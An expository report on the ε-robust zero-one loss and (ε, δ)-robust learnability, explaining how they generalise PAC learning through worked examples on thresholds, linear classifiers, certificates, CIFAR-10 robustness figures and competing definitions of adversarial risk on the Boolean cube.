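# The ε-robust zero-one loss and (ε, δ)-robust learnability, and how they generalise PAC learning

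## What does PAC learning promise, and what does it leave out?

The ε-robust zero-one loss scores a classifier by counting an answer as a mistake if some change to the input, no larger than ε, would lead to a wrong answer. A task is (ε, δ)-robustly learnable if an algorithm can find, from a limited number of examples, a classifier whose error under this loss is at most δ. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) set out both definitions in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. They remarked that ordinary PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard mathematical model of learning from examples, is the case ε = 0.

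### Learning from a sample

A binary classifier is a function f that takes an input x, usually a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label, 0 or 1. A probability distribution D describes how often different inputs occur. In the simplest setting, every input has one correct label y. The ordinary zero-one loss is 1 if f(x) ≠ y and 0 if f(x) = y. The error of f is the average of this loss over D, which equals the probability that f mislabels an input drawn from D.

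The learner is an algorithm that receives n labelled examples, drawn independently from D, and outputs a classifier. It has no direct access to D or to the rule that labels inputs correctly. The learner also needs a concept class, a set of classifiers fixed before any data arrive, to specify what kind of rule to look for. One example is the class of thresholds on a line. Inputs are single numbers, and for each number a the class contains the classifier that answers 1 if x < a and 0 otherwise. For instance, x could be the temperature of a fridge, and the label 1 could mean that milk keeps there for a week.

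A concept class is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every α and β between 0 and 1, and given enough examples, outputs with probability at least 1 − β a classifier whose error is at most α. How many examples are enough may depend on α and β, but not on D or on which member of the class is correct. This report uses α and β where most textbooks use ε and δ, because Bubeck and colleagues use ε and δ for other quantities.

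The PAC accuracy α is the share of future inputs that the classifier may get wrong. The PAC failure probability β bounds the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a classifier that gets more than that share wrong. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains why neither can be zero in general. β must be positive because a random sample may happen to contain only one point, repeated, and α must be positive because even a representative sample is finite and misses some fine detail of D.

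Their proof for thresholds is short. Let a* be the true threshold, and let two stretches of the line, one just to its left and one just to its right, each carry probability α. If the sample contains a point from each stretch, then any threshold that fits the sample lies within the two stretches, and its error is at most α. The chance that all n examples miss a given stretch is (1 − α)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−αn), so the chance of missing either is at most 2e^(−αn). This bound falls to β once n reaches ln(2/β)/α. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, 106 examples are enough for any distribution D. Halving the error bound α doubles that number, while making the failure probability β ten times smaller adds only about 46.

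The model goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which differs in some details. Valiant set both α and β to 1/h, using a single number h, and noted that two separate numbers would be more precise. His learner could never answer 1 where the truth was 0. It also had to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of h and of the size of the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave running time out of the definition, and Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, adds "efficiently" when she wants to include it. The separation matters later because a task can need few examples but an infeasible amount of computation.

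Another variant, from Kearns's *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning* (1990), is closer to what Bubeck and colleagues use. It draws positive and negative examples from two separate distributions and requires a small error on each, so a classifier cannot do well by ignoring a rare label. Kearns reports that this version is equivalent to the single-distribution one for polynomial-time learning.

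### Which classes a learner can handle

Any rule that picks a threshold fitting the sample is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses from the class a classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Without the restriction to a class, ERM could choose a classifier that predicts badly on new inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe one that repeats the labels of the examples it has seen and answers 0 everywhere else. It makes no mistakes on the sample, but in their example it is wrong on half of all new inputs.

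The VC dimension v of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, determines whether the class is small enough. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they cannot label two points 0 and 1 from left to right, because a threshold that assigns 0 to the left point also assigns 0 to the right one. So v = 1 for thresholds, although the class is infinite. For intervals on a line v = 2, and for upright rectangles in the plane v = 4.

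A class is PAC learnable exactly when v is finite, and any form of ERM will then learn it. Up to constant factors, learning requires at least (v + log(1/β))/α examples, and (v log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α are enough for ERM. The theorem is about the ordinary zero-one loss and is not guaranteed to hold for other losses.

All of this assumes the realizable setting, in which some member of the class makes no errors. Suppose that one carton in ten spoils early, or lasts when it should have spoiled, for reasons unrelated to the fridge. The best threshold then has an error of 0.1, so no learner can reach 0.05. In the agnostic setting, the learner only has to come within α of the best error in the class. Sutherland explains that the name comes from not caring whether a perfect classifier exists. A class is still learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, but the number of examples needed now grows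 with 1/α² instead of 1/α. At α = 0.05, that is a factor of 400 instead of 20.

A proper learner must output a member of the given class, while an improper one may output any classifier. For thresholds, a learner that returns the shortest interval containing all the examples labelled 1 is improper, because an interval has a left end and a threshold has none, but it still learns the class. In ordinary PAC learning, the choice does not affect whether a class is learnable, but it can greatly affect the computation required. Kearns recounts Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant's result that, for certain classes of logical formulas, finding a good formula inside the class is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless many other famous problems also have one, whereas finding a good formula in a somewhat larger class takes only polynomial time.

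### Small changes to an input

A norm measures the size of a change by assigning a length ‖z‖ to every list of numbers z. The length is zero only when every entry is zero, it doubles when z doubles, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The ball of radius ε, written B(ε), is the set of all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, so the points within distance ε of an input x are the points x + z with z in B(ε). On a line, both norms give the interval from x − ε to x + ε. In the plane, the Euclidean ball is a disc and the maximum-norm ball is a square.

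In high dimension, a change that is small in the maximum norm can be much larger in the Euclidean norm. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Adding 8/255 to every number, a barely visible amount, changes the image by about 0.03 in the maximum norm and about 1.74 in the Euclidean norm. The maximum-norm ball is a standard choice for images, as Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) note in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, because it limits how much any single pixel can change.

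An adversarial example is an input made by deliberately changing a real one slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a trained network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label. They found such a change for every image they tried, and the changed images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

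Szegedy and colleagues' measurements on handwritten digits also show why ordinary testing had not revealed the problem. One small network had a test error of 1.64%. Random noise with an average size of 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused no errors on the training images, but changes chosen to fool the network, with an average size of 0.058, made it misclassify all of them. These altered images lie in what the paper calls low-probability "pockets", and random sampling around an image hardly ever lands in one.

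Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a simple linear classifier has the same weakness. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image by whether the total exceeds a cutoff. An adversary who can change each pixel by ε can push every pixel's contribution toward the wrong side of the cutoff, which shifts the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of m and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196m. More pixels would increase the shift without increasing the size of the change in the maximum norm. Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the altered ones, which people could still read.

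The effect occurs even in untrained networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a common design for images, with random weights. They proved that, under conditions on the network's depth and width, moving an input x a Euclidean distance of about ‖x‖/√d is usually enough to flip the answer, where d is the number of entries in x, and that a single step of gradient descent finds such a change. For an image made of 150,000 numbers, this distance is roughly 1/390 of ‖x‖, ignoring constants.

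### Why the PAC guarantee is silent here

None of this contradicts the PAC learning theorems, which define error as the average loss over inputs drawn from D. The loss at each input depends on the classifier's answer only at that input.

Suppose again that the hypotheses are thresholds, and that D produces the input 0 with label 1 half the time and the input 10 with label 0 the other half. Once both have appeared in the sample, ERM may return any threshold above 0 and up to 10, such as 0.01. The error of that threshold is zero, which is better than any α requires. But if the label should still be 1 at 0.01, raising the input 0 by that much makes the prediction wrong. A threshold at 5 would withstand any shift smaller than 5. More data would not make ERM any more likely to return 5, since every further example would be a 0 or a 10, and both thresholds fit those perfectly.

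Kearns illustrates the general point with a child who grows up in a jungle and learns to recognise life-threatening situations. The child never sees an oncoming truck, so might not recognise one as dangerous. By the PAC standard this hardly counts as an error, because trucks almost never appear in the jungle. Kearns considers this reasonable, since a child who moved to the city would learn afresh from the examples there. This reasoning assumes that inputs arrive as D produces them. An adversary who can alter them afterwards can pick exactly the points that have no weight in the guarantee.

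### Four possible explanations

By 2018 researchers had proposed many defences, and attackers had broken most of them. Bubeck and colleagues noted that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten categories, the best defence of the time was less than 50% accurate under maximum-norm changes of around 0.01, while ordinary classifiers scored above 95% on unaltered images. Defences have improved since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public catalogue of defended classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images, and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

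Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn asked why every known method was vulnerable, and listed four mutually exclusive possibilities:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. A limited amount of data is enough to identify it, but the computation is intractable.
4. An efficient method exists, and nobody has found it yet.

Experiments alone do not easily separate these four possibilities, because a failed defence looks much the same under each, but precise definitions can. To settle whether a robust classifier exists, we need a definition of "robust" that applies to a classifier and a pair of distributions, without reference to a learner. Whether the data suffice depends on how many examples are needed when computing time is unlimited. Whether the task is intractable depends on the running time needed when the number of examples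 required is known to be modest. PAC learning already separates examples from computation in this way, but it lacks a loss under which the threshold at 0.01 scores worse than the threshold at 5.

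## What does the ε-robust zero-one loss count as a mistake?

Bubeck and colleagues fix a norm ‖·‖ and a radius ε. For a classifier f and an input x with label i, their Definition 2.1 sets

ℓ_ε(f, x, i) = 1{there is a z in B(ε) with f(x + z) ≠ i}.

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The vector z is the change that an adversary makes to the input, and B(ε) is the ball of all changes no larger than ε. Since i is the label of the original x and does not vary with z, the loss is 0 only if f outputs i at every point within distance ε of x. The robust error of f on a distribution is the average of this loss over inputs drawn from it. Some other definitions compare f(x + z) with a different label.

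The thresholds at 0.01 and 5 from the previous section have the same ordinary error but different ε-robust losses. With ε = 1, the threshold at 0.01 incurs the loss at the input 0, while the threshold at 5 incurs no loss at 0 or 10.

An input x incurs the loss if f is wrong at x, or if f is right at x but wrong somewhere nearby. Experimenters usually report robust accuracy, which is 1 minus the robust error. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that f classifies an input correctly and gives the same answer throughout the ball around it. This definition works equally well with ten labels instead of two.

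### The region of wrong answers, enlarged

Let Wᵢ be the set of inputs at which f does not output i. The loss at an input x with label i is 1 exactly when some point of Wᵢ is at most ε away from x. The inputs that incur the loss are therefore those in Wᵢ or in a border of width ε around it. If Dᵢ is the distribution of inputs with label i, the robust error on Dᵢ is the probability of this enlarged region under Dᵢ.

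A larger ε widens the border and removes nothing from the region, so robust error never decreases as ε grows. Robust error is at least as large as the ordinary error because every ball contains the change z = 0. The two are equal at ε = 0 because z = 0 is the only change with length zero.

For a positive ε, the ordinary error can be 0 while the robust error is 1. Suppose D₁ is a uniform distribution on a stretch of the line, and f answers 1 everywhere except at the whole numbers. The ordinary error on D₁ is 0, because a random point has probability 0 of being a whole number. But every point on the line lies within 0.5 of a whole number, so at ε = 0.5 the robust error is 1. The low-probability pockets that Szegedy and colleagues described in image classifiers raise the robust error in the same way, because they are close to many inputs but contain almost none.

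### Two thresholds on a line

Let D₀ be uniform on the interval from −2 to −1, and D₁ uniform on the interval from 1 to 2. This time the classifier answers 1 for points at or above a threshold t, and 0 for points below it. The thresholds t = 0 and t = 0.5 both give an ordinary error of zero.

Now let ε = 1. With the threshold at 0.5, an adversary must push an input x from D₁ below 0.5 to cause a mistake. A shift of at most 1 is enough when x is less than 1.5, which is the case for half of D₁, so the robust error on D₁ is 0.5. The robust error on D₀ is 0, because even the nearest input, −1, is 1.5 away from the threshold. With the threshold at 0, both robust errors are 0, because no input from D₁ can get below 0 and the only input from D₀ that can reach 0 is −1, a single point with probability zero.

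For any threshold t between −1 and 1, the same reasoning gives a robust error of ε − 1 − t on D₀ and ε − 1 + t on D₁, each clipped to [0, 1].

| Radius ε | t = 0, error on D₀ | t = 0, error on D₁ | t = 0.5, error on D₀ | t = 0.5, error on D₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

At ε = 2 the threshold at 0 has a robust error of 1 on both classes, although it classifies every unaltered input correctly. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers 1 has a robust error of 0 on D₁ and 1 on D₀ at every radius. Its average robust error over the two classes is lower than that of the threshold at 0 once ε exceeds 1.5, which is one reason to look at each class separately.

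The loss is the same whether f misclassifies one point in the ball or all of it. If the shift were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the threshold at 0.5 would misclassify only 1/16 of the inputs from D₁, rather than half. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue that an average over random changes is the better measure when the changes come from a source such as an imperfect sensor. They imagine a network for medical images that withstands every small change on 80% of the images but often fails under random noise on the other 20%. It could be worse for patients than a network that handles 95% of random changes overall, even if the second network withstands every small change on far fewer images. They offer their measure as a complement to the worst-case one, which seems right, because an adversary who can search the ball does not need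 the bad points to be common.

### Linear classifiers and the choice of norm

We can work out the loss exactly for a linear classifier f, which outputs 1 if the score w·x + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Here w is a list of weights, b is a number, and w·x is the sum of the entries of x, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose an input has label 1 and a positive score s. Adding z to the input changes the score to s + w·z, so the adversary tries to make w·z as negative as possible.

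The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·z can take when z has length at most 1. Reversing the sign of z reverses the sign of w·z, so the lowest value is −‖w‖*, or −ε‖w‖* for changes of length up to ε. The loss is therefore 0 if s is greater than ε‖w‖*, and 1 otherwise. Since s/‖w‖* is the distance from the input to the boundary between the two answers, in the chosen norm, the loss is 0 when this distance is greater than ε. For an input with label 0, the signs are reversed.

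The dual norm depends on the norm that limits the adversary:

- If the Euclidean norm limits z, the most damaging z points directly against w, and ‖w‖* is the Euclidean norm of w.
- If the maximum norm limits z, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights, which is why that sum appeared in Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation.

Suppose that x has 100 entries, every weight is 1, the score is 5 and ε = 0.1. The Euclidean norm of w is 10, so a change in the Euclidean ball can lower the score by at most 1, to 4, and the loss is 0. The sum of the absolute weights is 100, so a change in the maximum-norm ball can lower the score by 10, to −5, and the loss is 1. This change lowers every entry by 0.1 and has a Euclidean length of 1, ten times what the Euclidean ball allows. The classifier withstands any change shorter than 0.5 in the Euclidean norm or 0.05 in the maximum norm, so a claim that it is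 "robust at 0.1" has no meaning until we name the norm.

Trained networks are also sensitive to the choice of norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's maximum-norm ranking. Their results were on average 23.5 percentage points worse when the test took the worst case over several norms.

### Perturbation sets other than balls

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) replaces the ball with a perturbation set U(x), the set of inputs an adversary may substitute for x. The loss is 1 if f gives any member of U(x) a label other than that of x. This is the loss in Definition 2.1 if U(x) consists of all points within distance ε of x, and the ordinary zero-one loss if U(x) contains only x.

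The extra generality is useful because a norm ball describes many realistic changes badly. Shifting a photograph by one pixel hardly alters what people see, but it can greatly change pixel values at sharp edges. A maximum-norm ball big enough to include the shifted photograph would also include very noisy versions of the original. Some points in the ball are not images, because adding z can push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. Text has no obvious norm. Brau and colleagues describe a method that instead counts edits, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a token (a word or piece of a word).

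A perturbation set can also be asymmetric. Suppose the inputs in the interval example are sensor readings that may be up to 1 too high but never too low, so U(x) is the interval from x to x + 1. Inputs from D₁ can only move further from the boundary, and inputs from D₀ cannot go above 0. The threshold at 0.5 now has a robust error of 0 on both classes, compared with 0.5 on D₁ under the symmetric ball.

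When the perturbation set is a ball around x, the robust error is never lower than the ordinary error, because the ball contains x. Montasser and colleagues require only that the perturbation set U(x) is not empty, so it need not contain x. If a sensor always reads exactly 1 too high, for example, then U(x) contains only x + 1, and a classifier that corrects for this can have a lower robust error than ordinary error.

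Robust error is also defined only when the set of inputs that incur the loss is measurable, meaning that the distribution assigns it a probability. Some choices of U violate this condition. For example, let N be a non-measurable set and p a point outside it, and let U(x) be {x, p} if x is in N and {x} otherwise. A classifier that is wrong only at p then incurs the loss on N and at p, so its robust error is undefined. Hanneke and Shaeiri rule this out by assuming that for every measurable set A, the inputs x whose U(x) intersects A also form a measurable set. When U(x) is a norm ball, the set of inputs that incur the loss is measurable for the classifiers in this section and for any classifier that compares a continuous score with a cutoff.

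### Attacks and certificates

There is no simple formula for the distance from an input to a neural network's decision boundary, and exact methods can take time exponential in the network's size. So in practice, researchers bound the loss from above and below.

An attack searches for a change to the input that makes the network err. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack, moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, pulls it back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. If the search ends at a point that the network gets wrong, the loss at the original input is 1. If it fails, the loss may be 0, or the search may have missed a point in the ball that the network gets wrong. The share of test inputs on which an attack succeeds is therefore a lower bound on the robust error for those inputs. Equivalently, accuracy under attack is an upper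 bound on robust accuracy for the same inputs.

Some attacks give a closer bound than others. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one kind of network scored 51.31% on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step version of PGD with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, it scored 42.43%, so the PGD score was at least 8.88 points above its robust accuracy.

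A certificate is a proof that no change in the ball makes the network misclassify a given input, so the loss there is 0. Interval bound propagation, the kind that needs the least computation, tracks the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. For example, a small network with a single input x might compute h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, x), and output 1 if the score h₁ − h₂ − 0.75 is positive. In this example, the input is x = 1, its label is 1, and ε = 0.1.

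1. The altered input lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. So h₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and h₂ between 0.9 and 1.1.
3. So the score is at least 1.8 − 1.1 − 0.75 = −0.05.

This bound is negative, so the method gives no certificate, even though the network is robust here. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at x = 0.9, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x = 1.1, but the lowest score that any single x produces is 0.15. We can repair the proof by splitting the range of x at 1 and bounding each half separately. The lower bounds are then 0.05 and 0.15, both positive, which proves that the loss is 0. Branch-and-bound methods keep splitting a problem like this until they reach a proof or find a mistake. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that exact verifiers typically work this way, and the number of cases makes them slow.

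Other certificates use a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that changing the input by a distance r never changes the score by more than L times r. If the score at an input is s, no change shorter than |s|/L can flip the answer. For a linear classifier, the smallest valid L is the dual norm of w, so this certificate gives exactly the distance derived above. For a deep network, multiplying the constants of the layers is an easy way to get a valid L, but the product is usually far larger than necessary, which makes the certified radius tiny. Designers therefore build networks whose layers all have a constant of at most 1.

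Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary one on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network scored the leading class 10.2 points above the runner-up, but a perturbation of Euclidean length about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The constrained network's answer was certified not to change for perturbations up to about 0.24. A large lead is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless we also know how fast the scores can change. A certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, so certified accuracy counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius.

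When researchers run a verifier and an attack on the same network and images, the robust accuracy must lie between the two results. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) did this for a small CIFAR-10 network on 200 test images. At a maximum-norm radius of 1/255, its verifier certified 50% of the images and the network classified 51% correctly under attack, which leaves two images undecided. At 2/255 both figures were 39.5%, so the robust accuracy on those 200 images is known exactly. The tradeoff was an ordinary accuracy of only 54%, far below what CIFAR-10 networks normally reach.

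A certificate is also reliable only if the program that computes it is correct. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally checked a published certifier and found flaws in it. In one demonstration, the program certified a network as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the digits. Such failures can come from rounding errors or from a common method of computing L that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, the computed L is too small and the certified radius is too large.

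### Current figures for CIFAR-10

The most robust model in Bunzel's July 2026 survey scores 75.28% at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. The 98 defended models he lists for this norm and radius average 53.44%. Bubeck and colleagues gave no exact radius for their 2018 figure of "below 50%", only changes "of order" 0.01, so the size of the improvement since then is uncertain. But 8/255 is of that order, and the best score at that radius is now more than 25 points above 50%.

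These figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and they apply only to the stated norm and radius. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% robust accuracy at the same maximum-norm radius, and 86.06% for Euclidean changes of up to 0.5. The second figure is higher mainly because the adversary is weaker, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces a Euclidean change of about 1.74.

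Certified accuracies are much lower. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that classifies 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its certified accuracy in the Euclidean norm is 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so at 0.5 it would be at most 55.8%, which is 30 points below the result of Wu and colleagues under attack.

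These are different networks, so the two numbers are not lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of either one. The gap has a lot to do with how the networks were trained. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains a network on the altered inputs that an attack finds, and so reduces a lower bound on its worst-case error. De Palma explains that the resulting networks do well under attack, but that verifiers cannot certify much about them in a reasonable time. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound, and produces networks that are easier to verify but less accurate on ordinary images. We therefore don't know how much of the 86.06% would remain against a perfect adversary.

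More computing power alone is unlikely to bring the maximum-norm figure close to the 99.5% that the best ordinary model reaches on unaltered images. In an analysis cited by Brau and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robust accuracy at 8/255 grows with the scale of training. Their model reached about 74% after training on 300 million generated images, with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They extrapolated the trend and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

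## Which label should a perturbed input be held to?

Definition 2.1 requires a classifier to give a perturbed input the label of the original. Whether that label is correct depends on whether the perturbation changes the object itself or only its measurement. Suppose milk keeps for a week if and only if the fridge is below 5 degrees. A fridge is at 4.5 degrees, an adversary changes the input to 5.2, and the classifier answers 0, meaning the milk will not keep. That answer is wrong if the adversary tampered with the thermometer, because the milk is still at 4.5 degrees, but it is right if the adversary warmed the fridge.

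### Three definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare the classifier's answer with. Let c be the true concept, which gives the correct label of every possible input, and let x′ stand for any input within distance ε of x. A classifier f incurs the loss at x if some x′ meets the condition:

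- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the true label of the original input.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer differs from the true label of the perturbed input.
- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the answer differs from the classifier's own answer on the original.

The risk of f is the probability that an input drawn from D incurs the loss. The corrupted-instance definition fits the tampered thermometer, and the error-region definition fits the warmer fridge. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball", because f must give one answer throughout the ball around x, and the error-region risk "exact in the ball", because f must match c at every point in the ball.

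Bubeck and colleagues use both the error-region risk and the corrupted-instance loss. Their introduction uses the first informally, describing the goal of robust learning as making it unlikely that some z in the ball gives h(X + z) ≠ f(X + z), where h is the learned classifier and f the true function. Their Definition 2.1 uses the second, comparing the classifier's answer at x + z with i, the label of the original input x. The formal version suits their setting better because a pair of distributions (D₀, D₁) fixes labels only for the inputs it can produce, so the perturbed input x + z may have no true label.

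A footnote in the same paper mentions a stricter variant that counts only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged. Diochnos and colleagues describe a version in which f(x′) must differ from both c(x) and c(x′). When there are only two possible labels, these conditions are equivalent, because c(x) and c(x′) must be equal if both differ from f(x′).

The intervals from the previous section show how far the definitions can diverge. D₀ is uniform from −2 to −1, D₁ is uniform from 1 to 2, and ε = 1. Suppose now that the true concept has its threshold at 0.5, so that points from 0 up to 0.5 truly have label 0, although neither distribution ever produces them. The risks, averaged over the two classes, are:

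| Classifier | Corrupted instance | Error region | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.5 (the true concept) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

The threshold at 0 has the lower corrupted-instance risk, and the threshold at 0.5 has the lower error-region risk. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that neither risk bounds the other. Under the stricter variant, both thresholds have a risk of 0.

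### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions that relate the three risks. If f(x) = c(x) on the original inputs (initial correctness), the corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks are equal. If no perturbation within the radius changes the true label (truth proximity), the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal. If both conditions hold, all three risks are equal.

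Truth proximity may also hold for most inputs and fail for a few. The corrupted-instance and error-region losses can differ only at an input whose ball contains points with different true labels, so the two risks differ by at most the probability of such inputs. In the table, this probability is 0.25, and the two columns differ by exactly that much in every row.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) says that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) notes that boats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are far apart, but that a handwritten 3 can easily become an 8, and some digits could pass for a 1 or a 7. Whether the definitions coincide therefore has to be checked for each dataset and each radius.

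### What remains at radius zero

At ε = 0, the error-region risk equals the ordinary error because the only x′ is x itself, and the previous section showed the same equality for the corrupted-instance risk. Either risk can replace the ordinary error in the definition of PAC learning. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) uses the error-region risk and notes that the corrupted-instance risk could be used instead.

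When ε = 0, the prediction-change condition becomes f(x) ≠ f(x), which is impossible. Every classifier then has a risk of 0, even one that is wrong on every input, so this definition does not generalise PAC learning. The learning problem is also trivial at larger radii, because a classifier that always answers 1 has a risk of 0 and can be chosen without any examples.

Prediction change is still useful alongside the ordinary error, because the corrupted-instance risk is at most their sum. If a classifier is right at x, it incurs the corrupted-instance loss there only if a perturbation changes its prediction.

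### A true concept with a risk of 1

Much of the theory uses the Boolean cube, where an input is a list of d bits. The distance between two inputs is the number of bits in which they differ, and ε is the number of bits an adversary may flip.

A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed set are 1, so flipping any bit in the set changes the output. If c is a parity function and f = c, then f incurs the corrupted-instance loss at every input when ε ≥ 1. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that the true concept has a robust risk of 1 against itself under any distribution.

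In the journal version of the paper, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2021) add that a constant classifier does better. Under the uniform distribution, always answering 0 has a risk of 1/2. The constant classifier also does better than a conjunction, a function that answers 1 only when k chosen bits are all 1. With one flip allowed, the conjunction's risk against itself is (k + 1)/2ᵏ, because the adversary succeeds when all k bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0. Always answering 0 has a risk of 1/2ᵏ. For k = 3, the two risks are 0.5 and 0.125.

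There is a reasonable defence of the definition, even though this looks like a defect. Flipping one fixed bit of the parity pairs each input with another that has a different true label. Each is in the other's ball, so every classifier incurs the loss on at least one of them, and its risk under the uniform distribution is at least 1/2. If the flipped bit is a corruption and we want the label of the original, the corrupted input doesn't determine that label, so the risk should be high.

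Parity functions are easy to learn robustly under the error-region definition. Two different parity functions disagree on at least half of the cube, so a proper PAC learner with error below 1/2 under the uniform distribution must have found the true one. Its error-region risk is then 0 at every radius.

### Two dictators

Under the error-region definition, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that no non-trivial class on the Boolean cube is efficiently robustly learnable for all distributions, even if the adversary may flip only one bit. They call a class trivial if it contains at most two functions and these differ at every input. Efficient learning here requires the number of examples to be polynomial in d and the other parameters, so unlimited computing time would not help.

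Their simplest case uses dictators, functions that copy one bit of the input. Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ the second, and let D always produce inputs whose first two bits are equal, with the other bits random.

1. Every example has the same label under c₁ as under c₂, so no sample can reveal which of them is the true concept.
2. Flipping the first bit of any example gives an input x′ at which c₁ and c₂ disagree.
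3. Whatever f answers at x′, it disagrees there with c₁ or with c₂. Its error-region risks against the two concepts therefore add up to at least 1.
4. At least one of the two risks is 1/2 or more, and the learner cannot rule out that this is the one that counts.

An ordinary PAC learner has no trouble here, since c₁ and c₂ both have an ordinary error of 0.

The general proof follows the same plan. Any non-trivial class contains two functions that agree at one input and disagree at another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, the functions must go from agreeing to disagreeing at some step. If the distribution is concentrated on the input just before that step, the learner rarely sees an example where the functions differ, but a single bit flip is enough to reach one. Gourdeau and colleagues give every input positive probability, so examples that separate the two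 functions can occur, but they are too rare to appear reliably in a sample of polynomial size.

The test is arguably unfair. Gourdeau's thesis acknowledges that if one feature always duplicates another, an input in which they differ may not be a meaningful instance of the problem. The corrupted-instance definition can give a lower risk in such cases. Suppose that D makes the first three bits equal instead of two. A majority vote of the three withstands any single flip, so its corrupted-instance risk at ε = 1 is 0, whichever of the three bits is the true concept. The error-region argument still gives a risk of at least 1/2. The theorem is therefore compatible with the positive results for classes of finite VC dimension, from Montasser and colleagues to Hanneke and Shaeiri, because those results use the corrupted-instance loss.

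### How many flips a learner can tolerate

Robust learning can be hard even when the distribution is not contrived. Gourdeau and colleagues also studied monotone conjunctions, which require only that every bit in some chosen set be 1. Under the uniform distribution and the error-region risk, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn them robustly if the adversary may flip at most a constant times log d bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log d.

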